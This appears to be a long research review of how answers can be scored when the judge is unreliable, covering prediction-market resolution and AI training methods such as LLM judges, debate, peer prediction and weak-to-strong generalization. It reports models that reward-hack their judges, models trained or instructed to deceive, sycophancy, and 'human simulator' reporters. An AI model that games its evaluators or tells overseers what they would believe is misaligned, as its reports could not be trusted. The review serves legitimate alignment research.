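If the possible gain from a wrong ruling is $650,000 and 65% of the vote decides the question, voters must commit at least $1 million. Forcing a wrong ruling then puts at least $650,000 at risk, so it can't be profitable. After the vote, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds the ruling wrong, the voters who supported it lose their stakes, which help compensate the users they harmed.

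The researchers simulated this system on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, even all the money that UMA's voters had staked would have been too little. For the others, the researchers calculated how much the system would have to pay voters to check the evidence. If checking costs a voter $1 on average, $120 per market would be enough for 99% of them. If it costs $4, the system would need $480 per market, which is still less than the $750 bond for proposing an answer.

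The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated ruling and that the reviewer is always right. In practice, voters who expect an appeal would do best by predicting the reviewer. That helps if the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the token holders, but voters still have an incentive to predict a judge. An appeal also doesn't reverse the payout, so the market price would still mainly reflect how traders expect the vote to go.

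The proposal also leaves out ambiguous markets and cites the Strategy contract as an example of the difficulty. A reviewer can't fairly punish voters for missing an answer that the rules don't determine. The system would suit the most common disputes, which are about proposals made too early. It would help less with disputes about meaning, where traders have the most reason to think about the resolver.

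### Letting AI models rule

AI resolvers could make it affordable to examine every question. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested three language models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Each model received the same search results and gave an answer and a confidence level.

| Method | Share of questions ruled correctly |
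|---|---|
| **Best single model** | 82.4% |
| **Majority vote of three models** | 82.9% |
| **Vote weighted by confidence** | 83.4% |
| **Vote after the models read each other's reasoning** | 76.1% |
| **Only unanimous, confident answers (47% of questions)** | 97.9% |

If three models were each right 82% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 91% of the time. The actual vote was only half a percentage point more accurate than the best model because the models often failed on the same questions. Llama 3.3 was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek V3 got wrong.

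Some of these shared mistakes are easy to foresee. For example, all three models answered no when asked whether the S&P 500 would rise above a certain level by the start of 2026. It did, but the search results contained only old forecasts. The resolver in the earlier example makes the same error when it misses events in places with little press coverage. A trader could find such errors by running the same models before betting, so an AI resolver might make fewer mistakes than a person and still be easier to exploit.

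The study attributes the drop in accuracy after discussion to confident models persuading the others to abandon correct answers, but its own figures suggest that this explains very little of the drop. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even when all three models agreed before any discussion, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% in the experiment without discussion.

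The last row of the table is more promising. All three models gave the same answer with high confidence on 563 questions. If people ruled correctly on 99% of the other 626, the combined system would be right about 98.5% of the time. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same questions, so the models might do worse on new ones. A ruling counts as correct here if it matches Kalshi's, so developers who tune a system on this test are training it to predict Kalshi's rulings.

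### A stronger judge in training

Developers of language models can also replace a weak judge with a stronger one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how much this helps on tasks where no program can check the answer. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge whose scores from 0 to 9 stood in for the truth. Smaller models learned to imitate those scores, then judged other models during training. The gold judge gave no rewards during that training, so the researchers could use it afterwards to check whether the trained models had improved.

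Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this design in 2022 to study reward over-optimisation, in which a model's scores from an imperfect judge keep rising while the quality of its work falls. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with small judges that gave scores without reasoning first. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges of this kind only delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor detailed scoring criteria written by the gold judge prevented it.

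Small judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, but one model trained this way had learned a routine for making a failure to do the task look like the correct response. It used the routine consistently across the 100 or so outputs the researchers inspected. Models trained with these judges had received rising scores from both their own judge and the gold judge, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The gold judge still scored the inspected outputs highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such outputs. GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, preferred this model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

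The usual test of a judge did not predict these results. The table shows how closely three of the small judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| **14 billion parameters, no reasoning** | 87.8 | Scores eventually fell |
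| **4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge** | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| **4 billion, reasoning learned without copying** | 85.1 | Scores eventually fell |

The last two judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often but had opposite effects on training. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will resist the tricks a model discovers by training against it, because those answers don't contain such tricks. The judge that copied the gold judge's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, in which case the same outputs would mislead both.

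The problem was harder to notice with the stronger judges, because someone had to read the outputs to find it. With the weaker judges, it showed up in the gold judge's falling scores.

### Two models arguing before a judge

A judge might also do better with help from the models. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the right answer and a judge decides who won. The hope is that a specific objection is easier to check than a whole answer. If one model claims that a long program works, its opponent can refute the claim by producing an input that makes the program fail, and the judge only has to run the program on that input. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes theoretical work on debate rules that would provably let a limited human judge verify outputs far too complicated to evaluate directly.

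Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple form of debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, the judge did clearly better with the critic than with only the proposer's defence. Its rate of accepting wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and it rejected about as many correct ones. For the judge in the running example, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.10 would move the best report from 0.425 to 0.355, more than halfway to the truth.

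The critic helped only when it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. In the other two combinations neither condition held, and the judge did less checking itself once it could rely on a critic's opinion. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

Evidence from human judges is also encouraging, though the effect was modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, accuracy didn't improve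 (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so people who are right 57.6% of the time provide only a weak training signal. That signal would still favour true statements on average, but a debater might learn which false statements people find convincing. The debaters in this experiment had no such training, but Carro and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which debaters did. In one, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. The other found that debate training led to less exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

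Debate has a deeper problem with what researchers call obfuscated arguments, in which nobody can locate the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but not which step to challenge. If they pick a step at random, it will be sound 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will look right.

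In a 2025 proposal called prover–estimator debate, the opponent assigns each step of an argument a probability of being right instead of having to find the mistake. If an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. If each step has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%, so the method needs honest debaters to find arguments that don't depend on such small differences, and some true claims may have no such argument.

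Even a good debate has to end with something the judge can check. In the diamond example, an honest debater could point out an odd reflection in the video. But if the glass copy looks perfect, the judge can't check which AI is right.

### Checking a few answers properly

A judge who is unreliable on most questions might still be able to settle a few of them beyond doubt, for example by paying experts to work on each one for a week. Suppose the organiser of a forecasting tournament does this for a randomly chosen share c of the questions and lets the usual judge decide the rest. Forecasters don't know in advance which questions will get a check. The probability that a question ends in "yes", and therefore the best report, is

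cp + (1 − c)m.

With p = 0.30, m = 0.425 and c = 0.2, the best report is 0.06 + 0.34 = 0.40. Checking a fifth of the questions removes only a fifth of the gap between the best report and the truth.

The same checks achieve much more if the unchecked questions don't count. The organiser ignores the usual judge and multiplies the penalty on each checked question by 1/c, which is 5 here. The expected penalty for a report of q is then

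c × (1/c) × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²],

which is the ordinary Brier penalty against the truth, so the best report is 0.30. Honesty would be optimal without the multiplication too, but multiplying keeps the average stakes the same, so forecasters have as much reason to work hard as before. The drawback is that luck matters more. For a forecaster who reports 0.30, the standard deviation of the penalty on one question rises from about 0.18 to 0.59.

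Hanson uses a similar lottery in *News Error Markets*, a proposal for betting on whether judges would find errors in news stories. The lottery pays for careful judging when the bets are small. Suppose people have bet $1,000 on a claim, the organiser may take at most 10% for judging, and a proper investigation costs $500. The organiser gambles all the bets at once, with a one-in-five chance that they grow to $5,000 and a four-in-five chance that they become worthless. If they grow, 10% is enough to pay the judge. A contract that would have paid $1 if the judge found an error becomes a one-in-five chance of a contract that pays $5. If the judge is reliable and the probability of an error is p, the contract's expected value is 0.2 × 5 × p = p, so the market price can still be read as that probability.

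A forum post, *scaling prediction markets with meta markets*, adapts another idea it attributes to Hanson. Each market would have a side market on whether a professional arbitrator would uphold its ruling, and arbitrators would mainly check the doubtful cases. This could make a small number of checks much more effective. The judge in the running example is wrong about 15.5% of claims with p = 0.30, so if the side markets identified every error, checking fewer than a fifth of those claims could correct them all. But traders in the side markets would be predicting the arbitrator, and the post's author worries that too few people would trade in them.

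When a model chooses among possible answers, occasional checks may have no effect at all. In the first section's example, the answer more likely to be right (60% against 40%) was less likely to win approval (44% against 56%). If a reliable check replaces the judge's verdict with probability c, the better answer earns more on average only when

0.60c + 0.44(1 − c) > 0.40c + 0.56(1 − c),

which means that c must be above 37.5%. Below that, the model still does best by giving the worse answer. If only checked answers earn rewards, the better answer wins at any rate of checking. But developers then have to discard every unchecked verdict, so if they check 1% of a million answers, they have only 10,000 rewards to train on.

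### Questions that nobody can check

Random checks work only if every question might be checked. A trader in Hanson's lottery has enough reason to bet honestly because a reliable judge might settle the question they bet on. But when a reporter has to say whether the diamond is a perfect glass copy, the chance of a reliable check is zero (c = 0), and no multiplier can make up for that.

Suppose people could check the answers to 100 of a model's 1,000 training questions. One reporter is honest about all 1,000. Another is honest about those 100 and predicts the judge on the other 900. If training uses the judge's verdicts on the unchecked questions, the second reporter scores higher whenever it correctly predicts a mistake by the judge. If training doesn't use them, the two score the same, and, as in Theorem 5.2, perfect training results don't guarantee an honest reporter.

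The second reporter has to recognise which questions people can check, but this may not be difficult. o3 has already speculated about which hidden tests might run on its code, and a question about a program's output looks different from one about what happened out of a camera's view. Keeping the random sample secret wouldn't help, because it hides only which of the checkable questions people will check. Any reward for honesty about the other 900 would have to be based on something other than the truth, such as other people's answers.

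## Can answers be scored without a judge who knows the truth?

Some questions have no observable outcome to score answers against. Nobody will observe whether Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 without Russian interference, or how many lives a mask mandate would have saved in a country that never had one. But well-informed people are more likely to believe a claim if it is true, so their answers are related to one another as well as to the truth. Peer prediction uses this by scoring each person's answer against other people's. The crudest version pays people for agreeing, as UMA pays its voters, which rewards them for predicting each other. Better versions are meant to make honesty the best way to earn a high score.

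### Letting the closing price decide

Suppose the closing price settles a market, so that a "Yes" share pays 70 cents if the price is 70 cents when trading stops. A trader could buy at 30 cents and then set their own payout by pushing the price up to 90 just before the close. In a market settled by the event itself, traders who knew the price was too high would sell to this trader and profit when the event didn't happen. Here they profit only if they can push the price back down before trading stops.

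Hiding the closing time makes it riskier to push the price at the last minute. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) tested a self-resolving market with a hidden closing time on six people. In each of ten rounds, three of them traded in an ordinary market and three in the self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the share of black balls in an urn after seeing five random draws. The average squared error of the final price was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones, but nearly all of the difference comes from one round, without which the errors are 0.013 and 0.014.

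Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams had predicted this similarity. They expected traders to take the question at face value, and to assume that others would too, because the question is the only thing all traders have in common. One participant said almost exactly that afterwards. However, the instructions may have encouraged this by describing the price as the market's judgment about the urn, and nobody was trying to manipulate the market. The experiment shows that people can treat such a market like a normal one when they have no reason not to.

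### Answers that are more common than expected

Rewarding agreement also discourages people from giving unpopular opinions, even if nobody is cheating. If 40% of art experts think a painting is a forgery, those among them who expect to be outnumbered do best by calling it genuine.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, deals with this by asking two questions. Each expert says whether the painting is a forgery and predicts what share of the experts will give each answer. An expert who gives answer k then scores

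log(x_k / y_k) + Σ_j x_j log(z_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of experts who gave answer j, y_j is the average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and z_j is this expert's own prediction. The first part is positive if the expert's answer was more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. (Prelec also allows the second part a different weight.)

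If 40% of people answer "forgery" and everyone predicted that 25% would, that answer scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. "Genuine" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though more people chose it. The second part subtracts about 0.05 from everyone's score.

Honesty pays because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose the experts start out thinking that there is a 50% chance of forgery. They also know that 40% of experts become suspicious when they examine a forgery, and 10% when they examine a genuine painting. A suspicious expert now puts the chance of forgery at 80% and expects 34% of colleagues to be suspicious. An expert who noticed nothing puts it at 40% and expects 22%. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score comes on average to:

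| | Says "forgery" | Says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspicious expert** | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| **Expert who noticed nothing** | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Each expert does best by giving their real opinion. If the painting is a forgery, only 40% of the experts will say so, but the average prediction for "forgery" will be only 26%, so the correct answer will still be the surprisingly common one.

The proof requires enough respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the averages. Respondents must also share a prior, meaning they would all assign the same probabilities if they had seen the same evidence. Finally, each person's opinion must be a separate draw from some unknown distribution of opinions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the serum's score as a reward for training language models, states this last assumption formally. Its definition does not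 require the distribution to depend on the facts.

In the painting example it does depend on them, because experts are more often suspicious of forgeries than of genuine paintings. But if all the experts had learned from a textbook that describes the artist's signature incorrectly, the serum would still reward them for honest opinions, and those opinions would repeat the textbook's mistake.

### A market that settles itself

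Prelec's method collects everyone's answers at once. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which people also learn from one another:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they privately know, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability α.
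3. When it ends, the last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from q′ to q earns r log(q/q′) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).
4. The last k forecasters get a flat fee instead.

A forecaster who moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.60 earns 0.24 if the last forecast is 0.80, and loses 0.16 if it is 0.30.

Forecasters do best under this formula by reporting their expectation of r, so they are still predicting a judge. The design tries to choose a judge whose expected verdict equals the forecaster's own belief. Scoring people against the next forecaster wouldn't achieve that, because the next forecaster reads their report and can be misled by it. People would also be tempted to exaggerate and hope that others followed, because two matching forecasts of 0.9 get a better logarithmic score than two of 0.6 (a penalty of 0.33 against 0.67). If the report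 were hidden from the judge, forecasters would instead shade their reports towards what someone without their information would think.

The solution is to put many other forecasters, each with new information, between a forecaster and the last one, so that the forecaster's report hardly affects the last forecast. Suppose each forecaster has a private clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. By the paper's formula, 21 further forecasters are enough to keep the expected last forecast within one percentage point of a forecaster's own belief, whatever that forecaster reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula requires 149.

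Because the market ends at random, forecasters can't know whether they will get the flat fee. With k = 21 and α = 1%, a market lasts for 100 forecasters on average, and each report has an 81% chance of being scored.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest and people believe one another's reports, honesty is strictly the best strategy. They assume that forecasters are rational, are indifferent to risk and share a prior, and that their clues are informative and conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once you know whether the claim is true, learning that one forecaster's clue was misleading doesn't help you predict whether another's was. Existing proofs that ordinary prediction markets encourage honesty also need this independence assumption, but an ordinary market eventually pays out on the outcome even if the assumption fails.

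Forecasters could also defeat the design by coordinating. They have little reason to agree to repeat the same number, because then nobody improves on the previous forecast and the scored forecasters earn nothing. But if everyone swaps "yes" and "no", they earn exactly as much as they would by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such a swap implausible, which seems right for people who read the question in ordinary English.

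A minority of forecasters with another motive is more worrying. Suppose one forecaster in ten has an outside reason to report 0.95, and the others are honest and aren't misled by those reports. A forecaster who believes 0.30 then expects an average last report of 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.365, and does best by reporting that. An ordinary market would penalize the manipulators once the outcome was known. Srinivasan and colleagues haven't tested their market on people, and call such tests the most important next step.

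### Predicting another team of forecasters

A simpler method, reciprocal scoring, has been tested with people. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, intended it for policy questions and long-range forecasts. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes it as a search for a focal point, where the most accurate answer is the stable choice if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy.

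Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other can also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could settle on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable because nobody would gain by changing theirs alone. If they all know that one of them always does the careful modelling, only 500 million is stable. The method therefore depends on having some forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake.

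Another problem is that forecasters have an incentive to ignore anything they think the other team won't find. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

To compare the method with ordinary scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of June 2021. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. A control group got no reward for accuracy. In the table, lower numbers are better.

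| Group | Median error of best guesses | Median error of whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward for accuracy** | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| **Scored against outcomes** | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| **Scored against superforecasters** | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| **The superforecasters** | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups were indistinguishable in the accuracy of their best guesses, and both beat the control group. The group scored against outcomes did slightly better when the researchers counted the whole range of estimates. This is good evidence that people who have to predict careful forecasters will try to work out the truth. But the superforecasters' own prizes depended on the real outcomes, so the experiment still depended indirectly on a reliable judge. It didn't test what happens when everyone's reward depends only on other people's forecasts.

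The second study came closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, though on average they estimated the difference at only about 15%.

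Agreement between the teams didn't guarantee accuracy. The median forecast for all American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. A forecaster who had foreseen these figures would probably have scored badly, because most of the others predicted too few deaths. If forecasts had been scored against real outcomes, they might have been just as low, but the more accurate forecaster would have won.

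Despite this, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions about catastrophes that could end civilisation, where waiting for an outcome is no use. It may well be the best incentive available for such questions, but people who share a blind spot about these risks would not discover that blind spot by predicting one another.

### Peer prediction for language models

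AI developers have the same problem when a model's work is too difficult for them to check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried to solve it by asking several models the same question and scoring how much each answer helps to predict the others. A separate model, called the expert even though it can be small and weak, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert has just read (the source) earns

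log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 1% to 4%, the source scores log 4, or about 1.39. An answer that anybody could have guessed scores little, even if all the others agree with it. Qiu and colleagues also point out that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong can't easily predict the correct solution.

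In their main experiment, they first lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then took questions from a set of about 37,000 in mathematics, science, law and many other subjects, and collected answers from four copies of a Llama model, one of which they had told to deceive. A model with only 135 million parameters acted as the expert. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. This worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

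A weak expert can be an advantage because it relies on the source's answer to predict what the target will say, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions. A strong expert can often predict the target's answer without the source. When Qiu and colleagues tested judges on deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, the judges did worse than guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. They found the same trend with a model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which RLHF had made misleading without any instruction to deceive.

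Results varied widely across the 36 pairings of expert and participant, with the honest copy of a model outscoring the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions. The best peer-prediction expert's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with whether individual answers were correct, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. Developers who have a competent judge they can trust should probably use it instead of peer prediction.

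The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may be because models disagree less about background assumptions in scientific subjects. The method worked best in subjects where developers are already most likely to have other ways to check answers.

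### When models share their mistakes

Qiu and colleagues prove a result like the one for self-resolving markets. They show that if the models and experts share a prior, everyone does best when the models report their "personal answers". As with the truth serum, the theorem doesn't depend on where those answers come from, so it applies equally to a reporter whose personal answer is what a human would believe and to one whose personal answer is true.

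The vault shows what could go wrong. Suppose thieves have stolen the diamond in half of all cases, and people watching the video notice 60% of the thefts and never raise a false alarm. Several reporters know both where the diamond is and what people would believe. With an ideal expert, the average score for each comparison would be:

| What the reporters say | Average score |
|---|---|
| **All report the truth** | 0.69 |
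| **All report what people would believe** | 0.61 |
| **One reports the truth and the others report what people would believe** | 0.27 for the honest one |

Reporters get a slightly higher reward when they are all honest than when they are all human simulators, because the truth is harder to guess in advance than what people believe. But if they are all human simulators, one that switches to honesty loses more than half of its reward, so training that changed one reporter at a time would leave them all as simulators.

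The small advantage of shared honesty can disappear if reporters make mistakes when they translate the predictor's calculations into an answer about the diamond. If each reporter independently makes such mistakes in 10% of cases, honest reporters agree only 82% of the time and earn about 0.22, whereas they would still earn 0.61 by simulating people without mistakes. Reporters could plausibly be better at simulating people than at translating, because language models all learn from human writing, while each may represent the diamond in its own way.

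Srinivasan and colleagues assume that answers are independent given the truth, which would rule this out. If mistakes are independent and answers are more often right than wrong, only the truth can make the answers agree more than they would by chance. Human simulators violate this assumption, because when the diamond is gone and one of them says it's safe, the others will say so too.

There is good evidence that language models don't satisfy this assumption. In the earlier test of AI resolvers, the three models often failed on the same questions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) adds that estimates that look different aren't enough if their errors are correlated. It cites an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. This is encouraging evidence of the models' accuracy, but the study had only 31 questions, and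 a crowd can be fairly accurate on average even if its members share errors.

In Qiu and colleagues' tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when half or more were deceptive, the deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better at an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Weak experts also kept their advantage when the researchers mixed three honest and three deceptive models from different developers, so the method does more than reward the majority. But the researchers had told most of the deceptive models to give false answers, so each could invent its own. Human simulators would all give the same false answer, which is easier to predict.

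Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately optimal when the pool of models is large and diverse enough, even if the models have different priors. Such a pool protects against lies aimed at one expert's peculiarities, but enlarging it may not help when the models share a misconception, because adding more models with the same misconception doesn't make that misconception less common.

It might be better to remove the shared source's effect from the score. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which people paid to label data copy answers from a chatbot and so agree with one another. Its method scores people's answers conditional on an outside source of information, so workers get no credit for agreement that the chatbot's answer already explains.

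Developers could try this with a model of human belief in place of the chatbot. In the vault example, reporters that all say what people would believe would score zero, while honest reporters would score about 0.42, all from cases where people think the diamond is safe. This would need an accurate model of what people believe, and a reporter that simulates a slightly better-informed person could still score above zero. Reporters could also score highly by agreeing on a property of the predictor's internal state that has nothing to do with the diamond. Peer prediction can show that several reporters are using the same hidden information, but someone still has to establish what that information is about.

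## Can training teach honesty when the judge is flawed?

If an honest model and one that predicts the judge earn the same score in training, the score can't distinguish them. But the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies only to training methods that favour neither model. A method might favour the honest one, for example because honest answers are easier to learn or because the prompts already account for the judge's mistakes. The penalties on complexity and slowness proposed in 2021 were early theoretical attempts to make training favour honesty. Researchers have since tried other approaches on real models.

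### A strong student and a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human judge with a small language model. They trained this "teacher" on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger "student" on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

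(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the large model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

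Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, usually recovering only about 10%. Reward models are trained to do this, so it is the task closest to RLHF.

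The likely explanation is that the student has already learned a lot about the task. If the truth is easier to express using what it has learned than the teacher's mistakes are, the student learns the truth first. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. But students eventually learn the mistakes too. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

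Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also trained the student towards a mixture of the teacher's probability and the student's own answer rounded to yes or no, so that it could depart from the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student's answer rounds to yes, and that answer has a weight of 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes more confident in "yes" even though the teacher's probability favours "no". The method raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student.

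### When the teacher is easy to predict

We can learn little from these results about a judge whose mistakes the student can easily predict. To test that case, the researchers added the teacher's label to every question, in a line such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then simply copy the label. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. When the student could overrule the teacher, it fell from around 80% to under 5%.

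Human judges may be more like this teacher than like the ordinary small model. A large model has had little practice predicting a small one, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues accept that their main results may therefore overstate how well human supervision would work.

Later theory supports this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on a biased teacher's labels does not converge on the right answers. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student with good prior knowledge quickly overtakes its teacher, but the teacher's systematic errors limit how much the student can improve, and training for too long returns it towards the teacher's level. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns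 that students can become confidently wrong in their teacher's blind spots. Letting a student trust its own confidence would probably make those errors worse.

In practice, recovery has improved a great deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on preference data, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

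One of the agents' methods recovered 78%. It resembles the first section's correction for known error rates, but it estimates a and b separately for each example, using features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's own answer matches the teacher's. It then calculates the probability that each possible answer is right.

But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that had the right answers. They had a reliable judge to help them find a way to learn from a flawed one. Nobody has a reliable judge for questions beyond human judgment. When the researchers tried the 78% method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy improved by only half a percentage point, which could be chance. They suspect they drew out the model's own opinions poorly and that better questioning might help.

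A more direct way to test whether a model can learn to answer questions its judge can't is to train it on correct answers to easy questions only, then ask it hard ones. In the 2023 study, models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on somewhat harder puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. Large models generalized better from easy to hard on language questions. A model may therefore give honest answers to questions that no human can judge, but its success on easier questions is weak evidence that it will.

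### Telling the model who is judging

If a model is going to predict its judge anyway, developers could tell it which judge to predict. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put a description of the judge into every training prompt. After training, they instead describe a judge without the training judge's flaw. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the judge and can apply this to one it never saw in training.

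The test case for the method is sycophancy. A user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to say whether it is correct. Half the users' answers are wrong. The prompt gives the judge's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which determines s, the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **User is right** | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
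| **User is wrong** | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, which the prompt showed as 33% to 100%. Agreeing with a wrong answer gets more reward than correcting it when s is above 1, or about 67% on the prompt's scale. Since s averages 1, a model without the percentage in its prompt gets the same average reward either way, so training doesn't push it to stop agreeing. A model with the percentage gets the most reward by correcting the user below 67% and agreeing above it. In the final test, the prompt showed 0%, a value that never appeared in training.

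The model wrongly agreed in 47.9% of cases without percentages in its prompts, 47.6% with random percentages and 21.6% with correct ones. These figures appear to be shares of all answers, because each adds up to roughly 100% with the model's accuracy. If so, the model without percentages accepted about 96% of wrong answers, and the one with correct percentages accepted about 43%. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three remained sycophantic. If those three stayed near 48%, the other six must have averaged about 8%.

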